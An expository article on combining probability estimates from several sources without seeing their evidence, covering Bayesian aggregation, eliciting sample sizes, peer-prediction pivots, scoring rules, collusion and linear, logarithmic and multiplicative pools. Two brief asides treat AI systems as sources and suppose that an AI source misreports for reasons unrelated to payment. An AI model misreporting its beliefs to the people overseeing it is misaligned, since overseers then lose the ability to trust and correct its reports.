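# Combining probability estimates from several sources without seeing their evidence

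## What the coordinator sees and what is missing

Forecast aggregation, which statisticians also call opinion pooling, combines several probabilities or numerical estimates of the same thing into one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the examples of a climate panel that must submit a single report to the government and a jury that must settle the facts of a case. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (Lin and Chen, 2022) uses the example of tomorrow's chance of rain, which is 40% according to a web search, 85% according to a phone app, and 65% according to a friend who knows meteorology.

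A source is a person, panel, model or AI system that has evidence and sends a summary of its belief, called a report. A report might be a probability, or an average with a measure of spread. The coordinator forms the overall estimate from the reports without seeing the evidence behind them. If the source is an AI system, the coordinator may also have to judge whether its reports can be relied on at all, and is then called an overseer.

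If every source handed over its data and background knowledge, the coordinator could apply Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to all of it. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, describe this as the ideal but think it almost always unachievable. There may be too much data to pass on, companies keep theirs confidential, and experts often cannot say what their intuitive judgements are based on. The problem is worse with a very large statistical or AI model, because its estimate depends on a mass of internal parameters that nobody can read as a list of reasons.

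Evidence may fail to reach the coordinator even when every source can see it. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues analyse data in which 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. All the students had the same pictures, yet their guesses varied widely. Satopää and colleagues propose that different students used different parts of what they saw. For the coordinator's purposes, then, a source's evidence is only the evidence it used.

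The literature on this problem is about 65 years old. Dawid and colleagues credit the linear opinion pool, a weighted average of the reported probabilities, to a paper that Stone published in 1961. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine summary statistics whose information overlaps. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented his theory of how to use experts as the first fully Bayesian one. In the Bayesian approach, the coordinator treats each report as data, much like an instrument reading, and uses it to update its own prior. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls such procedures "supra Bayesian" and reviews two classes of method, these and the opinion pool. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, drew up a taxonomy and a long annotated bibliography of the work to date. Computer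 scientists have since studied how well a coordinator can do while knowing very little about its sources, but the set-up has hardly changed. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), an aggregator sees two experts' forecasts but not the signals behind them or the truth.

### The basic quantities

A game uses two fair coins. The first pays 8 if it lands heads, the second pays 6, and tails pays nothing. The total payout is equally likely to be 0, 6, 8 or 14, so its mean is 7. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25. This mean and variance are the prior, which is what everybody would say before anyone has looked at a coin.

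Now one source sees the first coin. If it shows heads, the payout must be 8 or 14, and the source reports the average, 11. If it shows tails, the source reports 3. An average over the cases that the evidence leaves open is called a conditional expectation. Either way, the source doesn't know the second coin, so the payout still has a variance of 9.

A second source, which sees only the second coin, reports 10 or 4. Covariance measures how far two such reports move together. It is the average product of their distances from their means. Here the products are +12 and −12 equally often, so the covariance is 0, and the sources share no evidence. If both had seen the first coin, the covariance would be 16, the variance of each report. It would also be 16 if one source saw the first coin and the other saw both. Satopää and colleagues show in general that when one source has all of another's evidence,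 the covariance of their reports equals the variance of the less informed source's report. Covariance can therefore serve as a measure of overlap. But two pollsters who sample politically opposed groups may have forecasts with a negative covariance, even if each has a useful but weak indication of the total vote.

A source is calibrated if its reports match outcomes on average, so that it rains on 30% of the days to which it gives a 30% chance of rain. A source can be perfectly calibrated and still add nothing to the prior, like a forecaster who says 30% every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days. A source with a consistent bias is still usable if the coordinator has its record. If rain has followed half of the source's 30% forecasts, the coordinator can read 30% as 50%, a correction that Dawid and colleagues call recalibration. Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues (2016) point out in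 *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework* that nobody can measure the bias without a run of past forecasts. They suggest assuming that there is none and scoring forecasts in a way that encourages calibration.

Much of the theory also assumes that all parties started from the same prior, so that reports differ only because evidence differs. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) has the assumption in a typical form: the experts share a prior, see different and possibly correlated evidence, apply Bayes's rule and report honestly. For Dawid and colleagues this is part of what makes someone an expert in the first place. Given identical information, the expert and the coordinator would hold identical opinions, and an expert who knows everything the coordinator knows, and perhaps more, deserves simple deference. A coordinator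 with one such source should adopt its report as it stands. With two sources it cannot adopt both, and the difficulty begins. (A coordinator that has private evidence of its own counts as one more source.)

The common prior is a strong assumption. Two people can read the same sales figures differently, and Satopää and colleagues concede that their framework leaves this out. They defend the omission on practical grounds, since hardly anyone could get a full account from each forecaster of how they interpret evidence. That seems a fair reason to start with a common prior, but it doesn't ensure that any particular group of sources fits the model.

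### Two identities

Two facts about conditional expectations do a great deal of work in what follows. Write Y for the unknown quantity, S for evidence that a source has yet to see, E for an average and Var for a variance. The first identity is

E[ E(Y | S) ] = E(Y).

The average of a calibrated source's possible future estimates equals its present estimate. In the payout game, the source's estimate is 7 before the first coin lands, and it will move to 11 or 3 with equal chance. The source cannot expect its estimate to rise on balance, because the present estimate already averages over everything the evidence might show. If it does expect a rise, it should raise its estimate now. Dawid and Mortera (2017), in *A Note on Prediction Markets*, derive the same property for a chain of experts who announce probabilities in turn, each knowing the earlier announcements. The experts' announcements form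 a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value.

The second identity splits up the variance:

Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | S) ] + Var( E(Y | S) ).

The total variance equals the expected remaining variance plus the variance of the estimate. For the source that sees the first coin, 25 = 9 + 16.

A rain forecast shows why the word "expected" is needed. If a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a prior of 30%. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 60% on a quarter of days and 20% on the others, which averages to 30%, as the first identity requires. The remaining variance is 0.24 after a forecast of 60%, which is higher than the prior variance, and 0.16 after a forecast of 20%. Weighted by how often each forecast occurs, the remaining variance averages 0.18. The forecasts themselves have a variance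 of 0.03, and the sum is 0.21. Good evidence can therefore leave a source less certain on a particular day, but not on average.

The identity also implies that more variance in a calibrated source's estimates means more information, as Satopää and colleagues stress. An uninformed source always reports the prior, while a fully informed source's estimates vary exactly as much as the outcomes do. This differs from the case of several thermometers in one room, where scatter in the readings is noise and less of it is better.

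### Full evidence against reports only

In the payout game, the coordinator loses no information by seeing only the reports. If the two sources report 11 and 10, both coins must have landed heads, and the payout is 14, which is higher than either report. The coordinator can infer the coin flips from the reports because each report corresponds to exactly one state of the evidence.

That does not hold in general, and two different estimates need separate names. The full-evidence estimate is the one the coordinator would form if all the evidence lay open. The reports-only estimate is the best that anyone can form from the reports alone. Lin and Chen write the first as the probability of the event given all the sources' signals and the second as its probability given all their reports. The two coincide if signals and reports match one to one; otherwise the full-evidence estimate can be much better.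 (The vocabulary in the literature is a trap. Lin and Chen reserve the word "omniscient" for an aggregator who sees the signals, whereas in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* the omniscient aggregator sees only the reports but knows how signals and outcomes go together.)

The reports can give the coordinator no information about a question that the combined evidence would settle. Suppose the same two sources each see one of the two fair coins, but are now asked for the probability that the coins differ. Each source reports 50% whether it sees heads or tails, because the other coin is equally likely to show either. Yet if they put their coins side by side, they would know the answer. Dawid and Mortera trace the example, with the event that the coins match, to a 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calls it the XOR information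 structure, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

No formula applied to the reports can recover what the sources jointly know. The formula receives the same input, 50% and 50%, in all four possible outcomes, so it must return the same output, but the right answer is "yes" in two of the outcomes and "no" in the other two. The best available output is 50%, which by Lin and Chen's calculation has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0 for someone who sees the coins. Asking each source for a variance as well would not help, because the variance is also the same whichever way its coin fell. Repeated announcements would not help either. Dawid and Mortera let the two sources announce their probabilities in turn, each hearing the other, and both keep announcing 50% indefinitely. The coordinator also can't tell that information is missing, because two sources who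 had not seen the coins would send the same reports.

The example depends on each coin being uninformative on its own, and Dawid and Mortera prove that repeated announcements leave everyone at the prior only under that condition. Where pieces of evidence add up, summaries can convey a lot of information. Dawid and Mortera use data on 82 car models to build a statistical model in which a car's price and features are jointly normal (a bell curve in many dimensions). One forecaster sees 11 features and the other sees 9 different ones. For one car, their separate price forecasts are 40.62 and 30.63, and the forecast from all 20 features is 39.74. When the two announce forecasts in turn, both reach 39.74 by the tenth round, because each announcement reveals one more number about the hidden features. A coordinator who gets a single report from each source does not receive these later announcements.

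Even when the reports contain everything that matters, the coordinator cannot compute the reports-only estimate without also knowing how the reports vary with each other and with the truth, and the reports do not contain that information. Ernst and colleagues consider two experts who give an event 60% and 80%. The plain average is 70%. If both experts began at even odds and saw entirely separate evidence, their odds of 3 to 2 and 4 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1, or 85.7%. Other assumptions about shared evidence give values in between, and Ernst and colleagues regard the choice among them as a practical matter that mathematics cannot settle.

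A long record of past reports and outcomes would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Lin and Chen show that the number of past cases needed to learn a nearly optimal rule grows exponentially with the number of sources when there is no restriction on how the sources' evidence is related. If the sources' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, the number of cases needed does not depend on the number of sources.

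### Two reports on one quantity

Most practical cases lie between the payout game and the coins that differ. Suppose everyone agrees on a prior for some quantity, and two calibrated sources then look at private evidence and report.

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50 | 100 |
| Source A | 60 | 40 |
| Source B | 56 | 50 |

The coordinator can use the second identity to measure how well informed each source is from the table. If A's remaining variance would have been 40 whatever its evidence showed, as happens when all the quantities are jointly normal, then A's estimate had a variance of 100 − 40 = 60 before A saw its evidence. Under the same assumption, the variance for B's estimate is 50. By this measure, A is somewhat better informed than B. The table does not include the covariance between the two reports, so it gives no indication of whether A and B read the same documents.

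The best estimate depends on how much evidence A and B share. If A has seen everything that B has seen, B's report adds nothing and the answer is 60. If they drew on largely separate evidence, each has found its own reason to move up from 50, which suggests a figure above both reports. An estimate of 58, halfway between the reports, looks safe, but both cases point to a higher figure. The coordinator has to decide what estimate to give and how much variance to attach to it.

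## What to ask each source to report

Sources A and B each sent a mean and a variance. When asked for their opinion, most people give a single number, which can leave out much of what the coordinator needs.

Nina and Omar have watched different tosses of a coin that may be biased. Nina saw 30 heads in 100 tosses, and Omar saw 5 heads in 10. Neither has any other opinion about the coin, so Nina puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3 and Omar puts it at 0.5. A coordinator who averages the two estimates gets 0.40. If Nina and Omar had shared their records, the coordinator would have counted 35 heads in 110 tosses, which gives 0.318. The plain average gives Omar's 10 tosses as much weight as Nina's 100. Weights of 10/11 for Nina and 1/11 for Omar would have produced the right answer, but the coordinator can't work out those weights from the two estimates alone.

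The problem remains when sources agree. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) compares a person who has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses with one who has seen 3 in 10. Both report 0.3, so any average of their estimates is also 0.3. But if the next ten tosses all come up heads, an estimate based on 3 in 10 should rise to 0.65, while one based on all 110 tosses should rise only to 0.358. The paper distinguishes the valence of a belief, which is the direction and decisiveness of the evidence, from its resilience, which depends on how much evidence there is. A probability alone conveys only valence. It takes the source almost no effort to give, and it may be enough if the coordinator knows that all the sources have about the same amount of evidence.

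### Asking for the amount of evidence

The coordinator can ask each source directly for an equivalent sample size, which is the number of tosses its opinion is worth. Nina can answer 100 and Omar 10, and the coordinator can then reconstruct the counts. A source that has never counted anything needs a less direct question.

The coordinator could ask each source for the variance of its uncertainty about the coin's long-run rate of heads, which shrinks as the source sees more tosses. In the usual model this variance is p(1 − p)/(n + 1), where p is the estimate and n is the number of tosses. It is 0.0021 for Nina and 0.0227 for Omar, and the coordinator can solve for n. The variance of the next toss would not reveal n, because it depends only on p. Nina's is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it would still be 0.21 if she had reached the same estimate after a million tosses.

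Goel, Reeves and Pennock, in *Collective Revelation* (2009), use a question that goes back to Winkler's work in the 1960s. Each source gives its estimate, then the estimate it would give after seeing some imagined new evidence. A smaller change means the first estimate was based on more evidence. For example, if the imagined evidence is ten heads in a row, Nina should go from 0.30 to 0.36, and Omar from 0.50 to 0.75.

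The coordinator also needs the prior. Suppose Nina and Omar both started with a belief worth 20 tosses, 10 of them heads. Nina would report 40/120, or 0.333, and Omar 15/30, or 0.5. Adding up these counts gives 55/150 = 0.367, which is wrong because it counts the shared prior twice. Removing one copy gives the correct answer, 45/130 = 0.346. The error grows with more sources, since each adds another copy of the same 20 imaginary tosses.

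The same subtraction works for sources A and B if all the quantities are jointly normal. The weight of a normal belief is its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The prior has a precision of 0.010, A's report 0.025 and B's 0.020. Subtracting the prior's precision leaves 0.015 for A's private evidence and 0.010 for B's. Removing the prior's contribution from the means shows that A's evidence alone pointed to about 66.7 and B's to 62. Both reported lower figures because the prior of 50 pulled their estimates down. The coordinator could not have worked this out from the reported means of 60 and 56 without knowing the prior.

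### When a short summary loses nothing

Nina's full record lists the results of 100 tosses in order. If the tosses are independent and the coin doesn't change, the order is irrelevant, and the coordinator needs to know only that she got 30 heads in 100 tosses. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because nothing else in the data would change the estimate.

Sufficient statistics are easiest to use with a conjugate prior, a form of belief that keeps its shape when evidence comes in, so that updating is just addition. A belief about the coin consists of a number of heads and a number of tosses, some of them imaginary. Each new toss adds one to the tosses and either one or nothing to the heads. For readings with a normal distribution and a known spread, the two running totals are the sum of the readings and their number. (Sources that cover different parts of a problem need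 other summaries, because their totals don't refer to the same thing.)

Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation for Aggregation*, worked out when a coordinator can get these totals from forecasts alone. In their model, everyone knows the prior and each source has privately seen some independent samples, but the coordinator doesn't know how many. She wants the posterior (the belief after the evidence) that she would have reached by seeing every sample herself. If she can recover each source's totals, she subtracts the prior from each, adds up what remains and adds the prior back once.

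She will also see one fresh sample of her own, and she pays the sources according to how well they forecast it. Frongillo and colleagues show that with a single sample she can learn nothing from a source beyond its forecast distribution for that sample. They prove that she can reach the full posterior if and only if any two bodies of evidence that lead to the same forecast now would also lead to matching forecasts after any further data is added to both.

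Their birdwatching example satisfies the condition. Organizers collect volunteers' estimates of how many birds of a species appear per minute, and want to give more weight to those who watched for longer. Suppose one volunteer saw 20 birds in 10 minutes and another saw 200 in 100 minutes. Both expect 2 birds in the next minute, but the first is less sure of the true rate, so the first forecast has a variance of 2.2, compared with 2.02 for the second. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution and the prior is negligible, the watching time equals the mean divided by the amount by which the variance exceeds it. That gives 2/0.2 = 10 minutes for the first volunteer and 2/0.02 = 100 minutes for the second.

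The coin fails the condition, since the forecast for a single toss is a single probability and 0.3 fits any number of tosses. Frongillo and colleagues get round this by letting the coordinator see two fresh tosses. She asks each source for the probability p of heads on the first and the probability b that the two tosses match. Someone who knows the coin's rate exactly would say b = p² + (1 − p)². Someone who is unsure of the rate should say a little more, because a head on the first toss is then a sign that the coin favours heads. The full formula is

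b = p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)/(n + 1),

and solving it for the sample size gives

n = (1 − b) / (b − p² − (1 − p)²).

Suppose Nina and Omar have watched separate tosses of the same coin, and each estimates the chance of heads as the share of heads seen so far. Each should report the probability that the next toss is heads and the probability that the next two tosses match. Nina saw 30 heads in 100 tosses, so she should report 0.3 and about 0.584. Omar saw 5 heads in 10 tosses, so he should report 0.5 and about 0.545. The coordinator can use each pair of probabilities to work out how many tosses that person saw, and then combine the two estimates into 35/110 without seeing any of the tosses.

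The result is elegant, but it depends on Nina reporting her answer very precisely. Her answer after 100 tosses differs by only about 0.004 from the 0.58 she would give if she were certain of the coin's rate. If she rounds to 0.58, the formula returns an infinite sample size. If she says 0.59, it returns 41. Rounding matters less for Omar, since changing his answer to 0.55 gives 9 tosses instead of 10. The method is therefore most sensitive to rounding for the best-informed sources. Where there is a choice, Frongillo and colleagues favour asking for means and variances, partly because those remain meaningful when the assumed model is slightly wrong.

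### Evidence or credences

Babic and colleagues conclude from cases like the coin that a group should combine its evidence, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice, and then work out the credence (degree of belief) that follows. The methods in most of the philosophical literature combine the credences themselves. If Omar's 10 tosses were among the 100 that Nina saw, the group has 30 heads in 100 tosses and should say 0.30. If the two records are separate, it should say 0.318.

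Babic and colleagues have in mind cases such as two doctors who both examined a patient, after which one studied clinical evidence and the other molecular evidence. The doctors can talk and identify which findings they share. Babic and colleagues accept that a forecaster who must combine two analysts' predictions without knowing what they were based on is in a different position. For that forecaster, their method is only a benchmark for judging which combinations would be reasonable. The coordinator in this problem is in the same position as this forecaster.

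Sample sizes alone aren't enough to combine estimates correctly when the sources' evidence overlaps. Goel and colleagues describe three coins, of which Alice and Bob each see two. Each truthfully reports one head and one tail. If the coin they both saw is a head, the other two are tails, and if it is a tail, the other two are heads, so the total number of heads can't be determined from their counts.

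A more practical objection is that many sources cannot state a sample size. A doctor with twenty years of practice has no tally to report, and for a one-off event such as a merger, it isn't clear what to count. Goel and colleagues concede that people may be unable to communicate their beliefs accurately even with every incentive to do so. They suggest looking for methods that require only easier judgements, such as the share of other sources each source expects to outperform.

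Still, a rough answer may be much better than none. Suppose Nina guesses that her opinion is worth 50 tosses and Omar guesses 20. Each is wrong by a factor of two, yet the pooled estimate, 25/70 = 0.357, has about half the error of the plain average. The pooled estimate is worse than the plain average if the less-informed source claims more. For example, if Omar claims 200 tosses and Nina 100, the result is 0.433. So Babic and colleagues seem right that a coordinator should want to know the weight of the evidence, but a self-reported weight helps only if the better-informed sources tend to claim more.

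### Asking what the other sources will say

Sources often know something about one another, so the coordinator can also ask each one to predict the others' answers. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy published a rule that uses such predictions for questions that the majority gets wrong. Suppose a coordinator asks a group whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and also what share of the group will say yes. The average prediction is 75%, but only 65% say yes. "No" therefore gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%. The rule selects "no" as the surprisingly popular answer, which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

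The rule works here because people who know the right answer also tend to know the common mistake. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect most others to agree, while those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Both groups predict a large "yes" vote, and the informed minority pulls the actual vote below the prediction. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains the logic using possible worlds. If the coordinator knew how the votes would split in a world where the answer was yes and in one where it was no, they could easily choose the world that fits the observed split. People's predictions of each other's votes help to estimate those two splits.

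Prelec and colleagues tested the idea by asking participants, for each US state, whether its largest city was the capital and what percentage of the other participants would agree with them. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, describes a replication by Wilkening and colleagues in which 89 people answered all 50 questions with probabilities instead of votes. One obvious weakness of the rule is that it would also select the answer of a minority that mistakes a rumour for inside knowledge, because that minority expects to be outnumbered too.

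*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) uses a similar extra question for numerical estimates. For example, a large crowd might be estimating how many heads a coin will give in 100 flips, when the true average is 60. Everyone has seen the same public sample, which happened to suggest 40, and each person has also seen a private sample of the same size. Each forecast is halfway between 40 and the number that person's private sample suggests. The errors in the private samples cancel out across the crowd, but the error in the public sample doesn't, so the average forecast is 50 however many people take part.

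Now each person also guesses the average forecast of the others. Everyone knows that the public 40 is in every forecast and, having no better guide to the others' private samples, expects them to match his or her own forecast. The average guess is therefore halfway between 40 and 50, which is 45. The gap between 50 and 45 reveals the direction in which the shared evidence has pulled the crowd. If everyone has private evidence and gives it weight w, the best estimate is

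average forecast + (average forecast − average guess) / w.

Here w is one half, and the formula gives 50 + 5/0.5 = 60. The coordinator usually doesn't know w, but w cannot be more than 1. Palley and Soll therefore propose a "minimal pivot", which adds the gap once and gives 55. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds it twice, which is exactly right in this example because w is one half. He proves that, in Palley and Soll's model with a large crowd, twice the gap is the largest correction that never gives a higher expected squared error than the plain average.

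Palley and Soll ran an experiment of this kind with 72 coins. They showed participants sample flips and asked for both numbers. Rilling reanalysed their data together with data from a study of grocery prices. The figures below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: everyone has a private sample | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
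| Coins: only some people have one | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
| Coins: informed people all have the same extra sample | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |

The minimal pivot cut the error by 29% where everyone had a private sample, but by only about 7% for groceries, where nobody controlled what each person knew. Palley and Soll also found that participants' answers tended towards 50, perhaps because people already believed that coins are fair. As a result, the pivot helped most with nearly fair coins and least with very biased ones. In Rilling's comparison on yes-or-no questions, the gains were large for general knowledge (from 0.319 to 0.238 on one set of 100 questions), but there were hardly any for basketball tournament results. This makes sense because some people know the answer to a quiz question, but nobody knows in advance who will win a game.

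These methods need a crowd, but the extra question could also help with two sources. The coordinator could ask A to predict B's report, giving a mean and a variance. If A has seen all of B's evidence, A can predict B's 56 exactly, with a variance of 0. If instead each has an independent noisy reading of the quantity, A thinks the truth is around 60 and expects B to have moved about halfway there from 50, so A answers 55, with a variance of 35. The coordinator can tell the two cases apart by the variances, since the means are too close. A has to know what sort of evidence B has and how good it is, which a colleague might know but a stranger probably wouldn't.

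### Paying for honest reports

So far every source has reported what it believes. If the outcome will eventually become known, the coordinator can give sources a reason to do so by scoring them with a proper scoring rule, under which the true belief has the best expected score. The best-known is the Brier score, which charges a source the squared difference between its report and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A source that believes the probability is p and reports r expects to lose

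p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The source cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when r = p. A source that believes the probability is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules give a source a reason to misreport its belief. If the coordinator penalized the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of the squared difference, a source that believed the probability was p and reported r would have an expected loss of p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. A source that believed 0.7 would then do best to report 1.

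Squared error also elicits a mean, since the expected loss from reporting r is (r − mean)² plus the variance. But Goel and colleagues prove that a score based on one yes-or-no outcome can elicit only the mean of a source's belief about the underlying rate. Eliciting the variance takes at least two outcomes, which is why the coin example needed a second fresh toss.

A source can report honestly without making an effort to learn more. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) considers two forecasters predicting a coin whose rate of heads is unknown. One never flips the coin and always says one half, while the other flips it endlessly and learns its exact rate. Both report truthfully. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the first forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25 and the second expects 0.167. A forecaster who values that reduction of 0.083 less than the effort of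 flipping is better off not flipping at all.

The argument for proper scoring also assumes that the source cares only about its score. Suppose it gains k for each unit by which the final estimate rises, and the coordinator gives its report a weight of w. It now does best to report p + kw/2. With k = 0.4 and a weight of one half, a source that believes 0.6 will say 0.7. The coordinator could subtract the excess if k were known, but a source with a stake in the result has little reason to reveal it. The remedy is to make the payment for accuracy large compared with the stake. (This has less hold on an AI source, whose misreporting may have nothing to do with payment.)

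Sources can distort their reports even when they want the final estimate to be right. Suppose a coordinator averages the reports of two experts, the first believes the probability is 0.6 and the second believes it is 0.4, and each wants the average to match their own belief. If the second expert reports 0.4, the first can bring the average to 0.6 by reporting 0.8. The second responds by going lower, and the process stops only when the first reports 1 and the second reports 0. The average is 0.5, as it would have been with honest reports, but the coordinator can no longer tell how strongly either expert held their view.

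Sources can improve their Brier scores by colluding, even if none of them cares about the final estimate. If Nina and Omar honestly report 0.3 and 0.5, their losses add up to 0.74 if the next toss is heads and 0.34 if it is tails. If they agree beforehand to both report 0.4, the totals are 0.72 and 0.32. This reduces their total loss by 0.02 whatever happens, and they can split the gain. In general, colluding sources who all report their average reduce their total loss by the sum of the squared distances of their beliefs from that average. A coordinator who knows Nina's and Omar's sample sizes would then compute 0.40 instead of 0.318, because the reports no longer contain the disagreement that made those sizes useful.

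Guesses about other people's reports are even more vulnerable to misreporting, because the coordinator can score them only against what the others report. Peker shows that if the coordinator applies proper scoring rules to both the forecast and the guess, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no source gains by being the only one to misreport. Goel and colleagues reach a similar result for questions whose answer never becomes known, by scoring each source against the evidence that the other sources' reports imply. In both schemes, a source does best by being honest if it expects the others to be honest, so the coordinator has good reason to collect the reports separately, before the sources can confer.

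## Averaging the reports with an opinion pool

An opinion pool combines the reports with a fixed formula. The coordinator needs only the reports, usually a set of weights, and, for one of the formulas below, the prior. Pools are convenient because nobody has to specify how the sources' evidence is related, but the main criticism of them is that they leave this relationship out.

### Three formulas

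Suppose one source gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The linear pool is the weighted average of the reports, so with equal weights it gives 0.7.

The logarithmic pool, or log pool, uses a weighted geometric average instead. For each outcome, the coordinator raises each source's probability to the power of that source's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, odds are easier to work with. The two reports are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

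The multiplicative pool has no weights. The coordinator multiplies the sources' odds and divides by the prior odds once for each source after the first. If two sources report 0.9 and 0.5 and the prior was 0.5, the pooled odds are 9 × 1 / 1 = 9, or a probability of 0.90.

Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, derives the multiplicative pool from Bayes's theorem for a group whose members share some information and hold the rest privately. Dividing a source's odds by the prior odds gives the strength of its private evidence, so the formula counts each source's private evidence once and the prior once. With a prior of 0.5, the source that reports 0.5 has learned nothing relevant, and the pool gives the other source's 0.9. With a prior of 0.1, a report of 0.5 reflects strong evidence in favour, and the pool gives 0.988. With a prior of 0.9, the source that reports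 0.9 has learned nothing relevant, and the pool gives 0.5. The linear and log pools give 0.70 and 0.75 in all three cases because neither uses the prior.

The sources may not agree on a prior. Dietrich suggests asking each source for two probabilities, one based on the shared information and one based on all its information. The coordinator divides the second by the first to isolate the source's private evidence, then combines the sources' priors into a common prior with an ordinary pool. Equal weights are easier to defend for pooling the priors than for pooling the original reports, because every source's prior rests on the same information.

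The multiplicative pool also assumes that the sources' private evidence is independent given the truth. This assumption fails when some members of a group, but not all, share an item of evidence. Suppose three jurors start at even odds on a defendant's guilt. The first hears a witness who doubles the odds, and the second hears a different witness who triples them. The third hears both witnesses and also talks privately with the defendant, which doubles the odds again. The jurors report odds of 2, 3 and 12 to 1. The full evidence supports 12 to 1, but multiplying the reports gives 72 to 1. Dietrich's procedure recovers the correct odds by having each subgroup meet, identify the evidence its members share, and state the probability that evidence supports, but a coordinator who sees only the reports cannot arrange this.

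All three pools also work on whole distributions. If the reports of A and B describe normal distributions, equal weights give the following results.

| Pool | Reports of 0.9 and 0.5 (prior 0.5) | A and B: mean | A and B: variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 58 | 49 |
| Logarithmic | 0.75 | 58.2 | 44.4 |
| Multiplicative | 0.90 | 60.6 | 28.6 |

Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for clinical trials, gives the formulas for the linear pool:

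mean = Σ w × (reported mean)

variance = Σ w × (reported variance + reported mean²) − mean².

For A and B the variance is (40 + 3600)/2 + (50 + 3136)/2 − 3364 = 49. The average of the two reported variances is 45. The other 4 comes from the disagreement between the sources, since each reported mean is 2 away from 58 and 2² = 4. It is as if the coordinator had tossed a coin to decide which source to believe, and so was unsure about both the quantity and which source was right. By the second identity, the variances from these two kinds of uncertainty add.

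The log pool's variance doesn't depend on how far apart the sources' means are. The pool averages the precisions, which gives 0.0225, or a variance of 44.4. If B had reported a mean of 90 instead of 56, the log pool's variance would still be 44.4, while the linear pool's would rise to 270. Neither answer would be much use, because the linear pool's mean would be 75, a value that both sources consider unlikely. Penn recommends reporting a disagreement of that size separately, since pooling can hide it.

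The multiplicative pool adds the two reports' precisions and subtracts the prior's, which gives a pooled precision of 0.035. Of the three pools, only this one has a mean above both reports. The linear pool's mean cannot exceed 60 under any choice of weights.

### Conditions for choosing a pool

Early theorists often tried to choose between pools by listing conditions that a reasonable formula should satisfy. One condition is that merging some outcomes should not change the pooled probability of the others. Suppose two sources give three possible outcomes probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The log pool gives the first outcome 0.425. If the coordinator only cares whether the first outcome happens, it could merge the other two before pooling, making the reports (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The log pool then gives the first outcome 0.400. The linear pool gives 0.45 either way.

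The multiplicative pool can fail this test too. With a prior of one third on each outcome, it gives a probability of 0.94 that the first or third outcome will happen. If the coordinator merges those two outcomes before pooling, the probability is 0.976. The results differ because evidence that is independent given each of the three outcomes may not be independent given a merged pair.

Only linear pools pass the merging test in general. Dietrich credits McConway and Wagner with theorems from the early 1980s that show this under some technical assumptions. Suppose the pooled probability of an event is a function F of only the probabilities that the sources give to that event. Take three outcomes, to which the sources assign a, b and the remainder. The pooled probabilities must add up to 1 whether or not the coordinator merges the first two outcomes, so F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b). A function with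 this property that stays between 0 and 1 has to be a weighted sum. With only two outcomes, this argument does not apply, and many other formulas would qualify.

Another condition is that when everybody sees new evidence, the result should be the same whether the sources update before the coordinator pools their reports or the coordinator updates the pooled result. Suppose the sources again report 0.9 and 0.5, and a piece of public evidence is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Linear pooling gives 0.70, which the coordinator then updates to 0.903. If the sources update first, they report 0.973 and 0.8, which average 0.886. The log pool gives 0.923 in either order, because multiplying both odds by 4 also multiplies their geometric mean by 4.

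Statisticians call this condition external Bayesianity. Dietrich cites a theorem of Genest, McConway and Schervish on which pools satisfy it. Log pools do, and so do some more complicated formulas, but only log pools qualify if there are at least three outcomes and the pool must have certain further properties.

The log pool gives too little weight to new evidence that only one source sees. Suppose the source at 0.9 sees it and moves to odds of 36 to 1, while the other source stays at even odds. The log pool then gives odds of 6 to 1, or 0.857. It would give 0.923 if both sources saw the evidence, although the group has the same evidence in either case. The multiplicative pool gives 36 to 1 in both cases, provided that the coordinator also updates the prior when both sources see the evidence. Otherwise the evidence is counted twice. Dietrich proves that a pool of this kind gives the same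 answer in both cases if and only if its formula for setting the prior is externally Bayesian.

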